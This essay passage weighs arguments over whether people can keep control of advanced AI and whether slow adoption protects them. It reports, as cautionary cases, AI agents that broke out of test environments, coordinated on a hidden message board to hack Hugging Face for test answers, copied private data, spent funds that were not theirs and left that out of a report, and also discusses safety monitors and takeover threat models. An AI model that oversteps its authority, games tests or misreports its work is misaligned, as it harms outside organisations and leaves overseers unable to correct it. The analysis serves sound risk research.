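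The history of science gives this complaint some support. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They spent years searching the colours of that light for the patterns a vibrating object would produce. The real explanation came from quantum theory and was entirely different. A poor comparison can therefore mislead the public and also determine what experts look for.

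People who defend analogies reply that forecasting is impossible without them. Advanced AI doesn't exist, so any forecast has to draw on things that do. Extending the trend of current AI systems also compares advanced AI to those systems. Even a critic of analogies who expects AI systems to grow up within our society, learn from our culture and take on human roles is describing them much like children. Stating a comparison openly makes it easier to challenge. Reference classes also depend on comparison, since somebody has to decide that the cases in a class are alike.

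This reply is convincing about forecasting in general, but it doesn't show that any particular comparison is good. A detailed model also still differs from a comparison because its causes are explicit, so other people can check each of them. Under Bartha's requirements, a comparison must make its causes explicit too.

Dogs are gentle with people largely because people have bred from gentle dogs for thousands of years, and breeders could see how an adult dog behaved before they bred from it. Nobody has bred chimpanzees this way, so a young chimpanzee's friendliness is poor evidence of how it will behave as an adult. AI developers resemble dog breeders in that they select for behaviour they like. But they can only select among current systems, which are less capable than advanced AI, so in that respect they are more like the family with the young chimpanzee. Whether AI is more like the dog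 or the chimpanzee therefore depends on whether good behaviour in a weaker system carries over to a stronger one. Researchers can begin to study that by comparing each generation of AI systems with the next.

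## Checking human control in advanced AI

People controlled past machines largely through simple features that nobody had to design. The machines had no aims, so they never worked against their operators. They stopped when people stopped tending them, so a crew had to keep choosing to run them. A steamboat engineer, for example, could stop his boiler by letting the fire go out. Operators could also switch their machines off, usually from where they stood.

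Some past technologies lacked one or two of the features that help people keep control. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down, which is why three cores melted at Fukushima. The rabbits that overran Australia needed no tending, and people had no simple way to stop them. But the reactor had no aims, and the rabbits couldn't work out what their hunters would do. Large-scale harm also used to require the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, as Vasili Arkhipov may have done when officers on his Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo in 1962. An AI system that plans, runs unattended for weeks and does the work of the people who might have refused would lack most of these restraints.

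### Why control might persist

The best-known case that people will stay in control of advanced AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They describe what they consider the median outcome, not a certain one. They also argue that AI will spread slowly, but their case for control doesn't depend on that.

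Narayanan and Kapoor start by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) expect growing capability to bring power, and power to bring a loss of human control. They doubt that anyone can keep a capable enough system from gaining power, so they rely on alignment, which means getting the system to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but think people can stop it from turning into power. For example, a system could be very good at chemistry but unable to order a reagent if nobody had given it an account.

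They also doubt that AI will get far ahead of people, because people will have AI to help them. Modern humans can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools, though their bodies hardly differ from those of their distant ancestors. On this view, the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who use AI systems.

The next part of the argument is that oversight takes many forms. Discussions of control often consider only two, trusting the system to behave well or having a person approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think approving every action will usually fail, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or the operator loses to a less careful competitor. Between these extremes, operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, give it access only to what its task requires, and make its actions reversible. They can also use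 simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading.

Finally, they argue that badly controlled AI is unprofitable because it makes too many mistakes. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that markets don't always work this way. Social media companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They also list steamboats among the industries that cut corners on safety until regulation made owners bear the cost.

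AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, later argued that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. A footnote adds that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### What long tasks change

Critics reply that AI agents lack the features that made earlier machines easy to control. Their argument doesn't require an agent to resent people or want freedom.

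1. An agent works towards a goal over hours or days, and nobody checks each step, because checking would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.
2. The agent meets obstacles, and it has to get past them to succeed.
3. Some of the obstacles are restrictions that people put there on purpose. Unless its training has taught it to respect them, it may treat them like any other obstacle.
4. Being switched off would also prevent success, so an agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid it.

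Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a system would never get far enough to be dangerous. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and the maker would redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training a system to maximise a single objective over a long period is known for going wrong. In a boat-racing game, for example, a program circled the same targets for points and never finished the race. But they expect agents built this way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

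*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, disputes the commercial part of their argument. AI developers are in a race, so a company may gain by releasing a system it can't fully control, and some developers think they must reach superintelligence first to make it safe. A single failure could also be enough to make a system dangerous.

The reply also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. Since about 2013, adding a person has not improved on the computer's play. Narayanan and Kapoor say that chess is special because it rewards speed. The reply offers protein structure prediction as a counterexample. Speed wasn't the obstacle there,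 yet people reached only about 40% accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Some of the reply's other examples are weaker. It describes ChaosGPT, a bot that posted threats online after its developer told it in 2023 to destroy humanity. This shows that someone will give an AI system a terrible goal, but the bot had no power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent a catastrophe by denying AI systems power. The reply makes a stronger point when it notes that armed forces already use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although weapons are among the few technologies that could cause a catastrophe.

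The two sides are partly talking about different things. The critics are right that agents lack features that were built into earlier machines. Narayanan and Kapoor describe controls outside the machine, which could do the same job. But a boiler cooled down on its own, while audits and monitors work only if somebody builds and maintains them, and whether companies do so is an empirical question.

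### Two predictions that others can check

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interest. They think people are already close to the limit in both areas, because much of what remains is chance. Persuasion matters more for control, since a system that could talk its operators into anything could talk them out of switching it off.

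In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published the strongest evidence so far on persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, they found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study clearly meets the requirement of trained human opponents, but it is less clear that it meets the requirement about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

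Their prediction therefore still stands as worded, but the reason they gave for it now looks doubtful. If professional canvassers were near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, nothing could have raised nearly three times as much as they did. An optimist can reply that persuading someone to give to charity is very different from persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard, and nobody has compared AI with trained people on the second task. The suicides that people have linked to chatbots, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites, involve the relevant kind of harm, but they don't show what caused the deaths or how a trained person would have compared.

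The evidence on forecasting is less clear. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute projected from the trend that the models would catch up by mid-2027. An AI system has also won a Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament.

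A single tournament win is limited evidence. If 100 people and 100 equally good programs enter a tournament, a program will win half the time. A program can also update its forecasts on every question around the clock, which helps in a tournament but may not help much with one important election. And the prediction is about trained teams with software, while tournament entrants mostly compete alone. A better test would have AI systems and such teams forecast the same several hundred political questions. The results so far suggest that AI is becoming as good as human forecasters, which is consistent with the prediction, but the trend suggests that it may become better.

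### What agents did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It had turned down some of their usual safeguards and tried to cut the models off from the internet. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to 12 May, during an earlier training run, when an agent that should have been working alone left a message for others. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May.

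Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how its agents hacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days through an unauthorised message board. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI's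 own account of the weeks before and after.

The agents' behaviour fits the critics' argument about obstacles. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up. One noted in its written reasoning that it shouldn't harm outside systems, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others wrote that the hacking was unethical and took no part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

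Narayanan and Kapoor expected such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous, but these agents were both ineffective and dangerous. Most already had the answer the test required, so the break-in didn't raise their scores. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. The agents still gained administrative access to internal systems and opened five customer datasets, apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to add that agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

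Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Some people at OpenAI could have acted much earlier. A team there had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that meant. They happened to wipe the board during repairs, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July.

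Other cases followed a different pattern. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* describes three incidents in which models made by Anthropic, another leading developer, got into real organisations during security tests. In some of the cases it covers, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models with internet access, so the boundary the testers thought they had set was not in place. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

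OpenAI has since published a list of incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that it had 19 entries by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent that was supposed to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of private tables. Another agent spent funds from a cryptocurrency account that wasn't its user's. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the currency existed only for testing and had no monetary value. But the agent didn't mention the source of the funds in its final report, and OpenAI found out three months later.

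Two sets of tests measured how often AI agents go beyond what they were asked or allowed to do. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models in a simulation with some safeguards off. An early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026). Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of thousands of runs, according to *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Neither figure is the rate in everyday use, which depends on the tasks and the safeguards.

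| Case | Scale | Harm | Who noticed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | About 700 agents | Private data opened, nothing public altered | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's security tests | Three incidents | Access to real organisations | Anthropic | TechRadar |
| OpenAI's list of incidents | 19 by mid-October | Private records copied, one system changed | OpenAI, often months later | Financiarul |
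| UK simulation | 29.2% and 6.3% of runs | None | The testers | The Next Web |
| University tests | 19.2% of runs | Not a real-world case | The researchers | SmarterArticles |

The British result is evidence on whether safety depends on capability. The record of past technologies couldn't show this because capability hardly varied. The more capable of the two models overstepped 4.6 times as often as the other. But two models are a very small sample, and they may differ in ways other than capability, including how OpenAI trained them to respect limits.

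### Did people lose control or regain it?

In Planned Obsolescence, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra describes the Hugging Face attack as a serious failure and a major warning shot, which she thinks might be the last one people get. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further, saying in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure. This is accurate, since agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July.

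On the other reading, people regained control every time. Hugging Face stopped the intruders within days, and OpenAI ended the tests and later paused some training. A manager at a security company argues in the TechRadar article that it was better to discover these weaknesses in tests than in a criminal attack. OpenAI had also left important safeguards off. It had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but didn't run them on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and software used in its public products cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

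This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary oversight can work. The estimate for the monitors may be too favourable, though, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve them. OpenAI also chose to leave the safeguards off, despite having a strong commercial incentive to avoid the embarrassment. Hugging Face bore much of the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect companies to neglect safety when others bear the harm.

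The attack also contradicts a central claim of the restated thesis, that risks arise when companies deploy AI and not while they develop it. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a system to prove reliable in less critical work before anyone trusted it with more critical work, but in this case the harm happened during the less critical work, which was a test.

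"Regained every time" is also too generous. The agent that spent the test currency finished its task without being stopped, and OpenAI found the transaction three months later. More importantly, the list can include only failures that somebody noticed. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* reports that AI developers told India's cyber security agency about several break-ins in the country that none of the affected organisations had noticed. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking into tens of thousands of possible breaches. Most of those may turn out to be trivial, but we can't assume the record is complete.

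The claim that "control failed" also needs qualifying. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for weeks, and it failed to direct them once they had turned from their tasks to breaking into other companies. But none of these accounts describes agents that people tried and failed to shut down at the source. Even when an agent kept deleting the email of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, after she told it to stop, she was able to stop it from her computer.

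Of the features that made old machines controllable, the off switch is the best preserved, while the need for constant tending has largely gone. The main weakness is therefore how long people take to respond. Eight days passed between the first serious break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's alert. The delay mattered little when only a few datasets were affected, but it could matter a great deal if the agents' access kept growing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. No agent has come close to doing this. The causes of outages at several American companies in November included a router installation and a software bug, though some people had suspected AI.

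Using AI to oversee other AI, one of the forms of oversight that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, could shorten the delay, because monitors can work as fast as agents. Its record is mixed. OpenAI's monitors flagged the Hugging Face activity well in hindsight. But when an agent copied 24 years of hospital data without permission, the AI model that graded its work didn't consistently flag the behaviour, and on 6 October a model doing automated checks itself tried to upload fraudulent reports. If the agent, its AI overseer and the victim all fail to raise the alarm, people won't know that they need to switch the agent off.

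## Checking slow adoption in advanced AI

A slow response like OpenAI's to the Hugging Face break-in does less damage when few people depend on a technology, and many optimists expect that to be true of advanced AI for a long time. Past technologies took decades to spread, so people could find their faults before most of the world used them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too.

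Slow adoption can protect people only if AI spreads slowly and slow spread prevents the kind of harm people fear. Economists have good figures on how fast technologies spread, but they collected them mainly to explain why some countries are richer than others, and the figures don't record harm.

### How slowly past technologies spread

Economists distinguish a technology's adoption lag from its intensity of use. The adoption lag is the time between the technology's invention and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology after that, measured for example in kilowatt-hours of electricity per person. A country where only a few ministries have telephones has adopted the telephone, but with low intensity.

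Within a country, the share of people or firms that use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. Zvi Griliches, an American economist, described the spread of hybrid corn seed across the Midwest this way in 1957. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Y is the share of users at time t, K is the final share, b sets the speed of growth, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Growth is slow at first, fastest when Y is half of K, and slow again as Y approaches K.

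*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describes two kinds of explanation for this shape. Potential users may differ in size, skill or wealth, so that each adopts the technology when it becomes worthwhile for them. Or people may learn about the technology from existing users, in which case they will also hear about accidents. This is one way slow adoption could make a technology safer.

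*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average of 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years for 31 technologies in the same number of countries. The later studies build on the earlier data and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The studies also infer when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of its growth curve there, and a few of the resulting estimates put its arrival before its invention.

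These averages mostly describe latecomers. Rich countries typically adopted a technology 20 to 80 years before the global average. That gave later adopters some protection, since they could see how a technology had worked elsewhere before adopting it.

Fink and colleagues say that the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The only two technologies in their data from after 2000 have even shorter lags, 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 years for 4G. Spinning spindles and powered ships had lags of well over a century.

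Part of this fall comes from the way the economists measured it. A lag can't be longer than the time since the invention, so a network from 2009 could show a lag of at most 14 years by 2023. For mobile networks, the data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. The economists also date 3G and 4G from their commercial launch but solar power, which has a lag of 56 years, from a laboratory cell of 1954. The start date is ambiguous for AI too. ChatGPT reached users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026). Counting from 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models, gives a lag of about five years.

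Still, the fall is too large to be only an effect of measurement, so relying on the average is risky. Someone who used only the average would have expected ChatGPT to take about 41 years to reach the typical country. The trend that Fink and colleagues fitted to their data implies about 8 years for a technology from 2022. Both figures are far too high if the technology is ChatGPT and the lag is measured from its release.

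WIPO notes that technologies spread quickly when they can use existing infrastructure, as language models use the internet, and slowly when they need new networks, as electric cars need charging stations. Even in recent decades, genetically modified crops have taken about 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies account for about 58% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries for only 28%. Knowing what kind of technology AI is should therefore help more in predicting how fast it will spread than knowing the average for all technologies.

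### Why factories took so long to electrify

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor, which factories adopted slowly. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates its first use in a factory to about 1883. David (1990), whose account they cite, reports that by 1899 motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines. The share passed 50% around 1919 and was nearly 80% in 1929. These figures fit an S-curve in which the share takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

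The old system explains much of the delay. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Many owners kept the shafts when they bought a motor, so a single motor drove 1,200 looms in one Connecticut textile mill.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives several reasons why factory owners didn't take electrification further sooner. Their old plants still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. To gain the full benefit, a firm needed a motor on each machine and preferably a new single-storey building, which many firms built only when investment picked up in the 1920s. Wages had also risen steeply after mass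 immigration from Europe ended, which made labour-saving layouts more attractive.

None of these reasons was caution about whether motors were dangerous, and a delay caused by old equipment ends when the equipment wears out or a competitor builds a new plant. Some of the reasons are also weaker for AI, because a firm can try a language model on the computers it already owns, without waiting for a power station or a new building. The need to reorganise work, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, does apply to AI. Much of a firm's knowledge is not written down, so each firm has to find out for itself where AI helps.

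Slow adoption also delayed some safety improvements. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the holes, so owners enclosed the belts in expensive towers. A factory with a motor on each machine didn't need the holes.

The effects of electrification were less gradual than its spread. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 this ratio grew by more than 5% a year, and its growth rate rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. A technology can therefore have modest effects for decades and then change an economy within ten years, and institutions that have adjusted to the modest effects may not be ready for the change.

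### How slowness could prevent harm

Slow adoption can protect people through the following steps.

1. A few people start to use a technology that has a hidden fault.
2. The fault hurts some of them, and someone traces the harm to the technology.
3. People respond by changing the design, making rules or giving the technology up.
4. The response takes effect before most people have started to use it.

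Whether step 4 happens depends on how fast use grows during the response. Suppose that harm becomes visible when 1% of people use the technology, that the response takes ten years, and that everyone would eventually adopt it. If adoption follows a logistic curve, the odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81. If that takes T years, the odds grow by a factor of 81^(r/T) during a response that takes r years.

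At 1% adoption, the odds are 1 to 99. If the climb takes 40 years, the odds grow by a factor of 81^(1/4), or 3, in ten years. That makes them 3 to 99, or about 3% adoption. If the climb takes 5 years, the odds grow by a factor of 81², or 6,561, in ten years, and adoption reaches 98.5%.

| Climb from 10% to 90% | Use after a 10-year response | Use after a 2-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.9% | 1.2% |
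| 20 years | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 years | 45% | 2.4% |
| 5 years | 98.5% | 5.5% |

Safety depends on how long a society takes to respond relative to how long the technology takes to spread. A society that responds in two years to a technology that spreads in five is safer than one that responds in ten years to a technology that spreads in twenty. Slow adoption is therefore a substitute for fast response, and a fast-spreading technology need not be dangerous if people can repair it quickly.

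The calculation overestimates how easily a fault would be detected. In a country with 100 million workers, 1% adoption means a million users. If the fault seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year, there will be ten cases a year. Doctors might notice them if the injury is unusual, but would probably miss them if it looks like a common illness. Some harms also take longer to appear than a technology takes to spread. Manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930, and chemists first warned that they could damage the ozone layer in 1974. By then the gases were in use throughout the industrial world.

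Other harms depend on wide use. If 1% of traders use the same program, its mistakes cost them money, but if most traders use it, the same mistakes could move the whole market. Fink and colleagues also describe early users as having more technical skill or more appetite for risk than most people, so a system could work well for them and fail for the cautious majority who come later.

If slow adoption had been the main safeguard of past technologies, the sharp fall in adoption lags should have brought more catastrophes, but it hasn't. This gives optimists some reason to think fast adoption is not dangerous in itself. It is only modest evidence, because the technologies that spread fastest were mostly for communication, and a mobile network could hardly have caused a catastrophe at any speed of adoption.

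### How fast AI is spreading

People around the world got access to AI very quickly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users. Countries had almost no time to learn from one another's mistakes, whereas with earlier technologies they often had decades.

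Regular use has grown more slowly. The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work, and Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* report its figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* draws on a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that also asks about hours. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis gives recent results in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). For *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey asked companies whether they were scaling AI agents beyond trials.

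| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who ever use AI at work | 21% in 2023 | 50% in February 2026 | Fortune, Tom's Hardware |
| Employees who use it daily | 12% in autumn 2025 | 13% in February 2026 | Fortune, Tom's Hardware |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% in mid-2024 | 39.2% in mid-2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 4.1% | 6.3% in mid-2026 | St. Louis Fed |
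| US firms that use AI | 18% | 22%, eight months later | Minneapolis Fed |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling agents | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 | McKinsey |

Survey results on firms' AI use can change direction quickly. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from Census data that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and had fallen sharply among firms with more than 250 employees. Within a year it was clear that adoption had not stalled, although the weighting means the estimate may not be comparable with later figures. McKinsey's survey also supports the sceptics, because the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

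If adoption follows an S-curve and everyone eventually uses generative AI at work, the growth in weekly use from 28.2% to 39.2% implies that use will take about 16 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The figures for hours give about 17 years. Either is about twice as fast as factory electrification. At the 16-year pace, if a harm became visible at 1% use and the response took ten years, use would reach about 14% by then. The estimate is fragile because it rests on two data points and an assumed final share. If only 60% of workers ever use generative AI, the same figures imply that the climb from 10% to 90% of that ceiling will take about ten years.

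Disagreement about how fast people are adopting AI is mostly about whether to count users or hours of use. A survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that AI use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also pointed out that buying a PC showed more commitment than opening a chatbot, because PCs were expensive and chatbots are cheap or free. They thought that, measured by hours, AI might even be spreading more slowly than the PC did.

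The newer figures weaken this reply but don't refute it. The share of work hours spent using generative AI is now 6.3%, well above their range, though the surveys may not count hours in the same way. Workers who use generative AI now use it for about a sixth of their working time. Their reported time savings equal 2.2% of all work hours, but people are poor judges of time saved. Nobody has comparable figures on hours for the early PC, so the comparison remains unsettled.

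Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". According to the St. Louis Fed's column (2026) on the study, at least a fifth of the workers in more than 80% of occupations use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. People who do nearly the same job differ a great deal in whether they use AI. This fits the view that habit and organisation limit adoption, as well as the technology's ability, since colleagues with the same tasks could use the same tools.

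Hours of use are also becoming a worse measure. They count people's time, which worked for the PC and still works for chatbots, because a chatbot does nothing until somebody types. An agent that works through the night adds no human hours. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board would have added almost nothing to this measure, even if every worker in America had answered the survey. Economists would need to count the tasks agents complete or the systems they have permission to change, which none of these surveys does.

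Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how many could be on the road at each stage. But one of their own examples shows that adoption isn't always cautious. Hospitals were already using a tool from the software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

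Regulation causes some of this slowness, and that part lasts only as long as governments keep the rules. WIPO found that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because approval was simpler there. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act as slowing high-risk uses. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the requirements for those uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

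### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Slow adoption matters most for harms that grow with the number of users, such as job losses. If firms take decades to reorganise around AI, workers have time to retrain and governments to change taxes and benefits. The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cites research in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed. Danish researchers found a similar pattern by age but no link to whether a firm encouraged AI use, and another study attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment, which is roughly what one would expect if adoption were still shallow.

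Catastrophes are different because they may need only one user. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about jobs on the speed of diffusion, but they grant that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. A criminal who uses AI to find weaknesses in hospital software doesn't need to retrain staff or persuade a legal department.

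On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the balance between attack and defence. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them, yet defenders benefited a lot because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make each of these harder to get. These obstacles are real, but none of them comes from slow adoption, and they apply much less to an attack on software, which needs little beyond a computer and access to the model.

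Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because the defenders are mostly organisations, which tend to adopt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended. Suppose that 1% of attackers and 1% of these organisations use the newest AI tools today, and that going from 10% to 90% takes attackers 5 years and the organisations 20. After five years, about 45% of attackers would have the tools, but only about 3% of the defenders. The numbers are invented, but attackers would pull ahead whenever they adopt faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help the weakest defenders catch up, which means speeding up adoption where it is naturally slow.

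They think restricting access to the best models would gain little time, since models that anyone can download are only months behind. If so, even an effective restriction gives defenders only months, while hospitals and small agencies may need years to change their systems. A few months would still help a software company that can fix a flaw in a week.

An AI system can also cause harm during development, before it is adopted. Nobody outside OpenAI had adopted the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Developers are usually the first to run a new system, before anyone else has had a chance to find its faults. If advanced AI were going to escape its operators, how quickly the rest of the economy adopted it would have little bearing on when that happened.

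Later versions of a technology can also spread much faster than the first one. The owner of an electric motor in 1900 had to replace it to get a newer one, but a firm that already uses an AI service may get a new model on the day the supplier switches it on. The firm's slow adoption of the service then gives no protection against a fault in the new model. Ordinary software has the same weakness. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers had adopted CrowdStrike's product over years, but the update reached those computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it.

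Suppliers can restore some of the protection by sending each update to a small share of customers first and waiting before they send it to the rest. CrowdStrike promised to do this after the crash. A staged release recreates the slow start of the S-curve, and it works if the fault appears within the waiting period. Staging wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer of the system that attacked it.

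## Checking whether failures of advanced AI can be corrected

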